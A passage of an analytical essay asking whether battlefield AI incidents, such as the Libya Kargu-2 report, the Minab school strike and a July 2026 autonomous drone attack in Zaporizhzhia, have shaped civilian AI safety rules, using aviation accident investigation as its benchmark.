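# Whether battlefield autonomy incidents have fed back into civilian AI safety norms

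## What would count as feedback from the battlefield

Armed forces have used computers to help find and hit targets for decades, and in recent wars they have begun to use AI for the same work. Some of these systems have failed, and people nobody meant to attack have died. Over the same years, legislatures, standards bodies and technology companies have been writing civilian rules to keep AI from hurting people on roads, in hospitals, at work and online. Military and civilian AI involve related technology and sometimes the same firms, so one might expect failures in war to shape the civilian rules, as plane crashes shape aviation rules. It is hard to judge whether they have without first agreeing on what would count as evidence.

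### Military systems and civilian norms

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A human decides when and where to activate it. A targeting decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for a human to approve or reject. The US military's main one is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. Automated air defences are older and consist of missile or gun batteries whose computers track and classify approaching aircraft and missiles. Depending on the mode, the operator either authorises each launch or watches the screen and has a few seconds to stop one. A battery in fully automatic mode fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, so the categories overlap.

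Governments have argued over how to define autonomous weapons for more than ten years, mostly in Geneva under a 1981 treaty on conventional weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that identify targets as well as selecting and engaging them, because a broader one might include ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Some states also want a legal requirement of meaningful human control, meaning that a person must understand a system's consequential actions and be able to direct or stop them, rather than only formally approve them. Decision-support software has received less attention. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on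 military AI other than autonomous weapons, 31 member states answered, compared with 73 that had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier.

A battlefield autonomy incident is an event in armed conflict in which a weapon or software that selects, ranks or engages targets contributed, or is credibly said to have contributed, to unintended harm or a near miss. The definition includes credible claims so that it covers events such as the strike on Minab, Iran, where software's role is disputed.

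Civilian AI safety norms are the laws, standards, company policies and accepted engineering practices that aim to prevent harm from AI outside the armed forces. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) surveys many of the bodies that write them. Legislatures have passed the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU and California use different legal definitions of an incident, and New York adopted California's. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC publish standards for managing AI risk, and the US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary framework. Companies set rules for monitoring their models and for what customers may do with them. Government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models and publish their methods. Researchers contribute working practices such as the safety case,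 a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Few of these bodies have a formal role in military matters. Bruun and colleagues describe a "clear separation" within the UN, where the mandates of the new scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance cover only non-military uses.

### How an accident becomes a rule

An incident can change a norm only if investigators find out why it happened, their findings are published, and somebody who makes rules acts on them. Any of these steps can fail. An army may investigate a bad strike thoroughly but classify the result, or a regulator may read a public report and do nothing.

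Civil aviation is the benchmark because the whole chain works most visibly there. Its investigators are separate from its regulators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finds the probable cause of every civil air accident and issues recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules. Investigators also do not assign blame, so people have less reason to hide things from them. Reports from the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board cite the principle in Annex 13 of the international civil aviation convention that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to determine liability.

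A recent accident shows the steps from an incident to a permanent rule. On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. According to FAA (2025) statements, the agency restricted helicopters over that stretch of river two days later. On 11 March, the NTSB published an urgent report, which found that a helicopter flying at the permitted 200 feet along the eastern bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner descending to runway 33. It asked the FAA to close that part of helicopter Route 4 whenever aircraft were landing on that runway or taking off from its opposite end. The FAA removed the segment from its charts within three days. On 23 January 2026, FAA's *Flight Restrictions in the Vicinity of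 Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA)* (2026) made the restriction permanent. The rule took effect immediately and allows only essential helicopter flights, such as medical rescue, active law enforcement and presidential transport.

The NTSB, a civilian agency, investigated the collision even though the helicopter was military, because it happened in civilian airspace and killed airline passengers. If the same crew had hit something over a war zone, no civilian body would have had the flight recorder. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), the board's chairwoman, testified publicly about the evidence, including the Army's faulty transponder settings and a 0.8-second press of a microphone key in the helicopter that blocked the controller's instruction to pass behind the jet. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*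 (NTSB, 2026) lists eight recommendations to the Army, out of the board's 50.

Even here, feedback slowed after its first success. In July, Homendy complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the gaps the board had found. Congress began its August recess without passing a final bill, and lawmakers did not announce a compromise until December, according to Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). The compromise would require military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace to carry equipment that helps pilots locate one another, except on high-security missions. That exception is a small example of a military exemption, a clause that excludes military, defence or national security uses from the scope of a civilian law or institution.

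### AI's incident databases

Civilian AI has adopted aviation's practice of keeping incident records, but not most of the institutions and procedures that produce them. The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, was set up to record failures so that developers could avoid repeating them, a goal taken directly from air safety. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, reviewed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports it held in March 2025. The database has no investigators and relies mainly on news coverage that members of the public submit and editors check. The editors have tried to get developers and deployers to add their own accounts, but only 5.8% of the incidents added since that effort began have any official response. Richards and colleagues accept that the database has fallen short of its original purpose, and they value it instead as a record of how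 companies, victims and lawmakers behave after something goes wrong.

They do point to one incident from which engineers could learn a great deal, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. One researcher used the published reports on it to identify 24 sources of risk, some in the technology and others in the company's organisation and culture. This was possible because the crash was a transport accident, so official investigators had examined it and published their findings. Most entries in the database have no comparable published investigation.

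Coverage is uneven as well. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined the AI Incident Database and its main counterpart, the AIAAIC Repository, as they stood in May 2024. Reporting to both was voluntary and brought the reporter no benefit. Four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, and its leading sources were American and British news outlets. A failure that no journalist heard about is unlikely to appear. Near misses are the hardest to record, and Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely use them as warnings.

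*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need after an AI agent caused harm: logs of its activity, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the tools it used. The paper calls for governments to make companies keep and share such data. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting under the EU's AI Act from liability and to create independent investigators, as aviation has done. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that the analogy with aviation has limits, because AI capabilities change quickly and experts agree much less about what to measure in an AI system than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

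### Trace, timing and difference

Feedback is a change in a civilian AI safety norm caused by what people learned from a battlefield autonomy incident. Causation is difficult to establish, but three tests help. An incident passes the trace test if a document links it to the norm, the timing test if the norm changed afterward, and the difference test if other sources would not have produced the same change anyway.

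Some traces are stronger evidence than others. A research paper that mentions a wartime failure shows that its author knew of the failure, and perhaps no more, because people often reach a view on other grounds and then look for a vivid example. A changed rule is better evidence because somebody with authority had to alter what others must do, and usually had to give reasons. Aviation shows how hard it can be to change a rule. The NTSB wants cockpits to have ADS-B In, a receiver that picks up the positions of nearby aircraft and would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the Potomac collision. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* records that the board had recommended requiring it 17 times since 2006, without success. Since repeated formal recommendations from an official investigator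 can fail to produce a rule, a citation in a conference paper is thin evidence that a norm has changed.

The absence of a documented link is harder to interpret. Armed forces classify reports, and engineers who change jobs take with them lessons they never wrote down, so a claim that is unproven for lack of a document may still be true.

Using timing to identify feedback depends on picking the right date. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after the collision-avoidance device in one cockpit signalled a climb and the controller told the same crew to descend. FlightGlobal reported that German investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to require pilots to follow the device whatever the controller says. ICAO made the change in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an account on a commercial flying site, and the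 investigators' final report came out the following May. Anyone who dated the lesson from the final report would conclude that the rule came first, but the investigators had sent their recommendation before the rule changed.

Überlingen also shows why the difference test is needed. Albright (2012), in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, notes that US rules already told pilots to follow the device, and that two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people had nearly collided in almost the same way in January 2001. According to MiGFlug, Japan asked ICAO for the same amendment eleven days after the Überlingen collision. Because two countries sought the same rule after separate events, nobody can be confident that the rule depended on Überlingen, although the collision presumably sped it up.

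Separate fields can adopt similar fixes independently because they face similar problems. Suppose a new standard told companies to rank the alarms from their AI monitoring systems by severity, so that staff do not learn to ignore them. That lesson could have come from missile crews or from air traffic controllers. Homendy's testimony cites research estimating that 81 to 87% of the conflict alerts controllers receive are nuisances, and the NTSB has recommended alerts graded by severity as a result. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, also has more than one possible source, since psychologists were studying it in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. A norm's resemblance to a military lesson about either problem is therefore not enough to show that the norm came from the battlefield.

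The Potomac rule does well on all three tests. The trace is very strong because the FAA cites both the collision and the NTSB's recommendation in explaining the rule. The FAA also states that proficiency evaluation flights do not count as essential, and the Black Hawk was on one when it crashed. The timing is clear from the dates.

Showing that the crash made a difference is harder, because the danger was already known. Homendy's figures show 4,067 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 on which a helicopter on the local routes and an airplane came within 1,000 feet of each other, and 348 on which they came within 500. After one near miss, the Eno Center for Transportation reports, a working group at the airport recommended moving or removing Route 4, and the FAA did not act. The agency's orders called for a yearly review of such routes, but it could not produce records of any for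 Washington. The same lesson had been available from other sources for years, yet the route stayed open until the crash, which is strong evidence that the crash led to its closure.

The Potomac rule is weaker evidence that the investigation itself led to change. The FAA restricted the airspace before the NTSB had published anything, and the permanent rule goes further than the NTSB asked, since it applies whichever runway is in use. Some of the change came from the shock of 67 deaths rather than from new knowledge. A wartime disaster could likewise frighten or shame a company or legislature into a new policy without teaching its engineers anything, which would not be feedback in the strict sense. The Potomac rule does qualify, because the inquiry found only 75 feet of separation on a route whose altitude limits some Army pilots had assumed would keep them clear of airliners.

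## Four answers and the arguments for them

Few people who write about military AI have asked directly whether its failures changed civilian rules. Most have argued about related questions, such as who should regulate weapons or who was to blame for a particular strike. Their arguments still support four different answers, though some do so only with an added premise.

### Civilian safety bodies left the military out

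One answer is that almost nothing has fed back, because the people who set up civilian AI safety bodies were not thinking about armed forces. In *Military is the missing word in AI safety discussions* (2024), a *Financial Times* article, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament now at Stanford University, noted that Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada had all announced AI safety institutes and that none of these governed military AI. The law had the same gap. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the Biden administration's executive order on AI made important exceptions for them, and Congress had passed nothing.

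Schaake argued that the harm had already begun. She cited reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* on Lavender, a program that allegedly identified tens of thousands of targets in Gaza. The Israeli army denies parts of that account. Schaake asked how meaningful political talk of AI safety could be if it left out military uses. In *AI and war*, a video for GZERO Media from about the same time, she urged governments to broaden the idea of AI safety to include binding rules for armed forces.

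Schaake's aim was to restrain armies, and neither piece discusses what civilians might learn from armies. Her argument answers the question about feedback only if we also assume that a body with no authority over military AI will not study its failures. That seems likely but not certain, since the staff of a safety institute could still read a public report on a bad strike and change a civilian test because of it.

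The AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, gives reasons to doubt that such reports will exist. In a post introducing its work on military AI, the institute says that only the companies supplying these systems know the details of how they perform. Outsiders cannot check, because the companies keep their development work secret and the military classifies how the systems are used. The institute adds that the usual tests of AI models have little bearing on safety-critical work. If so, even full disclosure might not show whether a system was fit to choose targets. The institute leans towards a moratorium on military uses until somebody produces the missing evidence.

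Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, thinks the supply of evidence is shrinking. *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an article on the institute's site, quotes her complaining that the Pentagon had halved its operational testing office. She also doubts that the commercial models the Pentagon was buying would meet the usual defence standards for critical uses.

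Khlaaf, West and Whittaker put some of the blame on what AI safety researchers chose to worry about. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), they argue that the debate about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, has focused on whether these could help somebody build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They say this hypothetical danger crowded out discussion of the surveillance and targeting that armies already do with AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and West went further, accusing AI developers of loosening safety thresholds in ways that speed up military adoption. If they are right, civilian bodies ignored the battlefield for reasons that declassifying a few reports would not fix.

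### Lessons about operators came back slowly

Researchers who study how people work with automated machines support a more hopeful answer. They start from the premise that the human supervisor is often the weak part of an automated system, and that human attention fails in much the same way in a missile battery as in a car. Armed forces met this problem early because they have run highly automated air defences for decades. Some of the people who studied those defences published their findings, which civilian engineers could then read.

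Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons before moving to a Washington think tank, supplied much of the general theory. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016) begins with toasters and thermostats, since the same analysis applies to any machine that performs a task on its own. To control one, a person must be able to predict what it will do and correct it when it does something else. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before anyone corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes.

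A weapon that waits for approval before each engagement lets its operator stop after the first error. A fully autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and every other weapon of its type might have the same fault. Better design, testing and training make such accidents rarer, but Scharre does not think these measures can ever rule them out in complex systems whose parts interact too fast for anyone to step in. He therefore wants a person in the loop as a fail-safe.

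John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, is less sure that the fail-safe works. He had worked with the Patriot missile system and related systems for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that supervising a nearly autonomous system means long boredom and then a sudden demand for expert judgment, which people handle badly. Operators lose skills they no longer practise, and they trust the machine more with each uneventful month. Crews need a deeper understanding of a more automated system to know when to overrule it, but managers often assume they need less training. A badly trained crew leaves an army with what Hawley calls "a de facto fully automated system", even if the rules require human control.

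Hawley applied this to self-driving cars. He predicted that drivers would not be able to stop what they were doing and take over smoothly when the software encountered something unusual. Such cars, like many weapons, are in what he calls the "dangerous middle ground", where the machine still occasionally needs a human to take over but the human is not ready to do so.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), addresses both civilian and military readers. It compares two air-defence systems with Tesla's cars and the cockpits of Airbus and Boeing, and concludes that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. It recommends qualification standards for users, consistent design, and regular reviews of an organisation's policies as its systems change. Oliverio (2026), in *AI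 military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses raised the same worry with Congress in September, saying that human approval may not be enough to secure control of AI-enabled military decisions.

All this makes a good case that military experience holds lessons for civilians, but a weaker one that civilians learned them. Hawley's own account casts doubt on the second claim. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about its reliance on Patriot's automatic mode, and the Army ignored it. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a member of the investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything. Hawley later wondered whether the promoters of self-driving cars had never heard of the older systems or thought them irrelevant. To show that civilians learned from the military, one would have to find engineers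 who used its lessons.

### The limits came from contracts and courts

Several European policy analysts saw the events of early 2026 as mostly political. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and a federal judge had blocked the label. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, concluded in *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) that the most important safety decisions about military AI were being made in "US contract clauses and US courtrooms, not legislatures".

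CFG argues that a supplier's terms of sale mattered unusually much because legislatures had failed to set more public rules. The European Parliament called in 2018 and again in 2021 for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but its resolutions are not binding. The AI Act leaves armed conflict to international humanitarian law, which has no provisions written for algorithms that help choose targets. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, so EU members now use it without the Act's safeguards. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states at a summit on responsible military AI endorsed its outcome document, while about 60 had endorsed the previous one in 2024.

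The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, makes a similar argument in *Europe's AI Blind Spot* (2026). It calls Anthropic's contractual preference one of the only limits on how the US military could use Claude, but considers it a poor safeguard because companies keep such protections only while it suits them. The foundation also addresses feedback more directly than most, saying that European states have encountered AI-enabled warfare through the war in Ukraine but have not turned the experience into policy. It wants the EU to review the AI Act's military exemption and consider tracking dual-use systems throughout their life cycles, including when they move from military to civilian use. An expert comment from the University of Oxford, *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026), likewise treats the dispute as a symptom of older gaps in how governments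 oversee military AI.

Campaigners also want political limits, but stricter ones. In the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), Amnesty International and other signatories asked companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. A supplier could comply without learning why a given system failed.

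That worries some AI researchers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that high-level policy alone cannot deal with the risks, because they come from how AI models behave. It proposes a legal definition that separates weapons built on modern AI from older autonomous weapons, and calls for involving AI researchers at every stage of regulation.

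CFG's observation also doesn't settle the question about civilian norms. A ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons is a company policy, but its main purpose is to restrain armed forces, so it hardly counts as a civilian AI safety norm. The limit on domestic surveillance comes closer to being one, but CFG does not trace it to anything learned from an incident. If CFG and the Böll Foundation have described events correctly, there may have been much political reaction but very little feedback in the strict sense.

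### The failures were human, or peculiar to war

On 28 February 2026, a US missile strike killed more than 150 people at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Many commentators suspected AI, but former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame (Albergotti 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The officials said the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. A fixed site like the one in Minab would have come from lists that analysts had compiled over decades, and people failed to notice that part of the compound had become a school. Software that compared old and new satellite images, or even a web search, could have caught the mistake. If the officials are right, the incident is an argument for more automation in checking targets.

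Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, reached a similar conclusion. He told Military Times in March 2026 that the missile had almost certainly gone to the coordinates it was given and that the main problem was how close the school stood to a military site. He had no inside knowledge of the strike, so this was an experienced guess. His own work illustrates the other half of the argument, that war has difficulties of its own. He said automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets his drones face because the enemy camouflages them.

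CNA, a US research organisation with long ties to the Navy, made this argument before Minab, in *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018). It examined common fears about AI in war and concluded that many of them assumed more than the technology could do, or treated a weapon as if it acted alone, when armed forces use weapons within a larger process for deciding on and applying force. CNA rated the actual danger behind these particular fears, measured in civilian deaths and friendly fire, as low.

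The combined argument is that failures can inform a rule about AI only if AI caused them and they could happen again in civilian life. If people or conditions found only in war caused the failures, a hospital or car company has nothing to gain from studying them. The silence that troubles Schaake would then be harmless, at least for civilian safety.

However, "human error" is often only the first explanation. Ding (2024) notes in *Machine Failing* that the US Navy blamed the crew when the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and 10 sailors died. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, and the Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues more generally that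 brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that designers have largely determined how well anyone can oversee a system by the time it is in the field. ARI therefore wants certification before the government awards a contract.

Minab may also turn out to be a mixed case. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that investigators had found that an analyst's note was missed and that computer systems did not exchange data.

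### What can be true together

These answers are more compatible than they first appear, partly because they concern different decades. Hawley and Kahn's team draw on missile systems that entered service in the 1980s. Schaake, CFG and the former officials discuss software armies have used in the past few years. Lessons from Patriot crews may well have reached civilian engineers over a long period while none have yet arrived from Gaza or Iran.

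Schaake's and CFG's arguments are also compatible. A company's contract terms matter as much as CFG says because legislatures left the gap that Schaake complained of. If both are right, there would be little prospect of technical feedback, because the bodies that write civilian rules would not be looking at military failures and the companies that do react would be reacting to politics.

Hawley and the former officials agree that people were the weak point. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) agrees, and suggests that how humans behave around these systems may be a bigger risk than how the systems themselves behave. But Hawley and the officials draw opposite conclusions. The officials conclude that the AI is not at fault when a human makes the mistake, while Hawley spent his career arguing that the human mistake is the thing to study, because the design and the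 training made it likely. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) takes Hawley's side in a civilian setting. It classes automation bias as a problem of people and organisations, not a fault in AI models, and therefore treats it as a risk to manage wherever experts use AI to judge safety. Hawley and Stein seem to have the stronger argument, since aviation investigators would not close a case on learning that the pilot had pressed the wrong button.

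### Where they part

AI Now doubts that outsiders can find out what happened. As Military Times reported, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March 2026 whether AI had identified the Minab school as a target, and in October Keating wrote that there were still questions about Maven's part in the strike. The human-factors research is evidence against this view. Hawley published *Patriot Wars*, a frank account of the Patriot system's failures, while working for the Army, although it appeared 14 years after the shootdowns. Kahn's team built its comparison from unclassified manuals and published inquiries.

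Even if the facts are available, it is unclear whether barriers or indifference keep civilians from using them, and the remedy depends on which it is. A legislature could lower barriers such as secrecy and military exemptions. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker describe something closer to indifference, since much of the material on military surveillance and targeting was available to anyone who looked. Hawley's account also suggests indifference. No classification rule kept the Army from using his 1992 paper, which he pressed on the people responsible for the system and its training. He reports the same "selective inattention" among the developers of automated cockpits and cars. His account calls for some caution because he is describing the neglect of his own advice, but the sequence of dates is hard to dispute.

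Those dates weaken the claim that civilian ideas about human oversight came from the battlefield. Hawley's warning summarised existing research on automation, so that research cannot have come from the accidents of 2003, though the accidents may have persuaded more people to take it seriously. People also keep learning the same lesson from civilian failures. Kahn and colleagues retell the case of the British Post Office, where managers trusted a faulty accounting system and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. A regulator could learn from that case to distrust nominal human control without knowing about Patriot. It will therefore be hard to show that military lessons about oversight pass the difference test.

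The last disagreement is over how much a failure in war resembles a civilian one. Matviyuk's camouflaged targets have few close counterparts in a hospital, although people also try to fool spam filters and chatbots. A more direct connection, according to AI Now, is that developers do not keep commercial models separate from the ones armed forces use, so a fault in a targeting system may also be present in an office assistant. The resemblance depends a lot on how one describes the failure. Few civilian organisations keep lists of buildings to destroy, but many act on old records that software passes along and nobody rechecks.

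## What is known about weapons that chose their own targets

Few cases of weapons choosing their own targets have become public, and accounts of even the best-documented one leave out facts an engineer would need. Such weapons should otherwise be the simplest kind of military AI to learn from, because nobody approves the final target, which leaves an investigator fewer human decisions to separate from what the software did.

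### Libya, March 2020

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-recognised government drove Khalifa Haftar's army back from Tripoli. The claim that autonomous drones attacked the retreating soldiers comes from *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), the final report of independent experts who advise a UN Security Council sanctions committee. The 548-page report covers the drone attack only briefly, as the *New York Times* noted in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

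*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study from the International Committee of the Red Cross, quotes the panel's passage in full. The panel wrote that "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It named one example of the autonomous weapons, the Kargu-2, a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM that can circle an area before diving at a target and exploding. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which it called "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

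The word "or" leaves open the possibility that ordinary remotely piloted aircraft did all the hunting. Elsewhere the panel wrote that the retreating troops faced "continual harassment" from both kinds of weapon, which suggests that the Kargu-2 was at least present. But "remotely engaged" fits a human operator at least as well as it fits software. The sentence about data connectivity describes the weapons' programming and gives no details of any particular flight. A drone that needs no radio link after launch might also be flying at a target a person chose beforehand.

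The Kargu-2 has both an autonomous and a manual mode, according to an NPR story carried by KPBS (2021). Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, pointed out that the panel had not made clear which mode was in use. The story, which is also in the AI Incident Database, quotes another specialist, Ulrike Franke, who doubted that the weapon had caused any casualties. The panel's two sentences about the attack do not mention any deaths.

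STM's own statements about the drone's autonomy are not good evidence. The Independent reported that, according to the company, the drone uses machine learning to classify objects and to "select and engage targets". After the UN report came out, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to the headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. A company has a commercial reason to exaggerate a weapon's autonomy in a brochure and a legal and political reason to play it down after an attack.

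The government's forces probably used a drone with an autonomous mode to pursue retreating soldiers. It has not been established that the mode was on or that the drone killed anybody. The panel may have had better evidence than it published, but the UN declined to comment when the *New York Times* asked.

The report attracted wide attention only after two writers, Zak Kallenborn and David Hambling, picked out the passage. The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?* reported that within about a week, several publications had tentatively announced that autonomous weapons had hunted humans for the first time. The article concluded that "the reality is messier".

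The civilian response was mostly to record the incident. The AI Incident Database lists it as incident 121, based on three press articles. The database's page *Tripoli-based government* gives the entry's title as "Autonomous Kargu-2 Drone Allegedly Remotely Used to Hunt down Libyan Soldiers". This is nearly as ambiguous as the panel's account, since it describes the drone as both autonomous and remotely used. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, went further. Its *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* called on governments to settle their arguments about definitions, but this was advice about arms control. Civilian engineers had no technical details to use, because nobody had published what the software detected or whether it made a mistake.

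### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

The evidence is much better for an attack six years later. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced drone that looks like a model airplane, crashed in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) is the fullest account, a *New York Times* report based on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

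According to these sources, the flight had several stages, and people controlled only the beginning:

1. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and launched it.
2. On the way, an onboard computer used stored images of the terrain to follow visual landmarks and stay on course.
3. Near the station, object-recognition software was to choose the exact aim point, most likely a propane tank, without asking anyone.
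4. The drone never got there. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering below.

Russia and Ukraine were already using AI in many drones, but mostly for what soldiers call the last mile, where a pilot picks the target and software steers the final approach. This helps when the enemy jams the radio. The Molniya's software also handled the last part of target selection, though humans had chosen the gas station. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". His description is probably more accurate than the air-defence commander's comparison with the *Terminator* films.

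### How strong the forensic evidence is

Investigators had several reasons to think the drone was autonomous, starting with the physical evidence. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a point-by-point summary by the Russian news site, says that the drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted a radio signal. This all but rules out a pilot on a radio link, but it does not show that the drone chose a target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would also transmit no signal.

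Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in the drones. These are small computers, sold for a few hundred dollars, that can run AI models without an internet connection. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that the module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module is good evidence of such experiments but weaker evidence about what happened on 6 July, because a drone might carry one only to navigate by landmarks, which also takes computing power.

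The strongest evidence is the software, which Ukrainian experts could examine because Russia had not encrypted the module. They found the terrain images and, they said, code showing which types of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A list of target types would be of little use in a drone that could only fly to a point on a map.

That finding, however, relies on Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war. Kramer's colleagues photographed modules inside two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. Meduza noted that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the *New York Times* article, and that Ukraine had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a computer but no antenna, before 6 July. The Ukrainian account is probably right about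 how the drone worked, but the last seconds of the flight are less certain.

### Two different failures

No one has shown that the Russian drone that killed three people in Ukraine selected them as targets, though headlines calling it "guided entirely by AI" suggest that it did. Its software was searching for propane tanks, and there is no report that it mistook a person or an apartment building for one. The three died because the aircraft failed to get past an obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* distinguishes this navigation failure from a targeting decision more clearly than most of the coverage.

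Civilian developers could learn different things from the two kinds of failure. If the targeting software had confused a bus with a fuel tank, anyone who builds object recognition might want to know which images it had trained on. Failure to clear a building is a more familiar problem, which makers of delivery drones must already handle. The cause of the collision is also unknown. The stored images may have been out of date, the drone may have been flying too low, or the software may have locked on to a fuel tank behind the building and steered straight at it. In the last case the two failures would be connected, because the choice of aim point would have set the drone's course into the building. The published accounts do not establish whether the drone had selected a tank before it hit the wall.

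Whatever caused the crash, nobody could call off the attack when the approach went wrong, because the drone had no radio link. The attack failed Scharre's condition that a person be able to correct the machine. A pilot watching the camera might have pulled up, although human pilots also crash drones.

Kramer also reports the argument that a munition able to see what it is about to hit is safer than an artillery shell. This argument depends on what the software looks for. The Ukrainians described code for finding targets, and it is unclear whether the drone could also have recognised bystanders and broken off the attack.

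This attack would have done harm even if the software had been perfect. A gas station is an ordinary civilian place, and a drone that hit its propane tanks could easily have killed more than three people. The deaths still count as a battlefield autonomy incident because, as far as anyone knows, the operators did not intend to hit that wall. But humans made the worst decision in the sequence, which was to send the drone to a gas station.

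### Whether it was the first

Bondar called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system had caused civilian deaths. Others broadened the claim as they repeated it. The Semafor article *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) said experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That version omits both "documented" and "civilian".

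*Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) describes a possible earlier case. It is a September 2025 entry in an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor uses AI to collect and summarise news. According to the entry, the V2U, a different Russian drone that can find and attack targets with no communication link, had already attacked groups of people, including at markets. The entry gives no place, date or number of victims, so the Zaporizhzhia case of 6 July remains the first with good evidence, though perhaps not the first to happen.

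### A debate about chips

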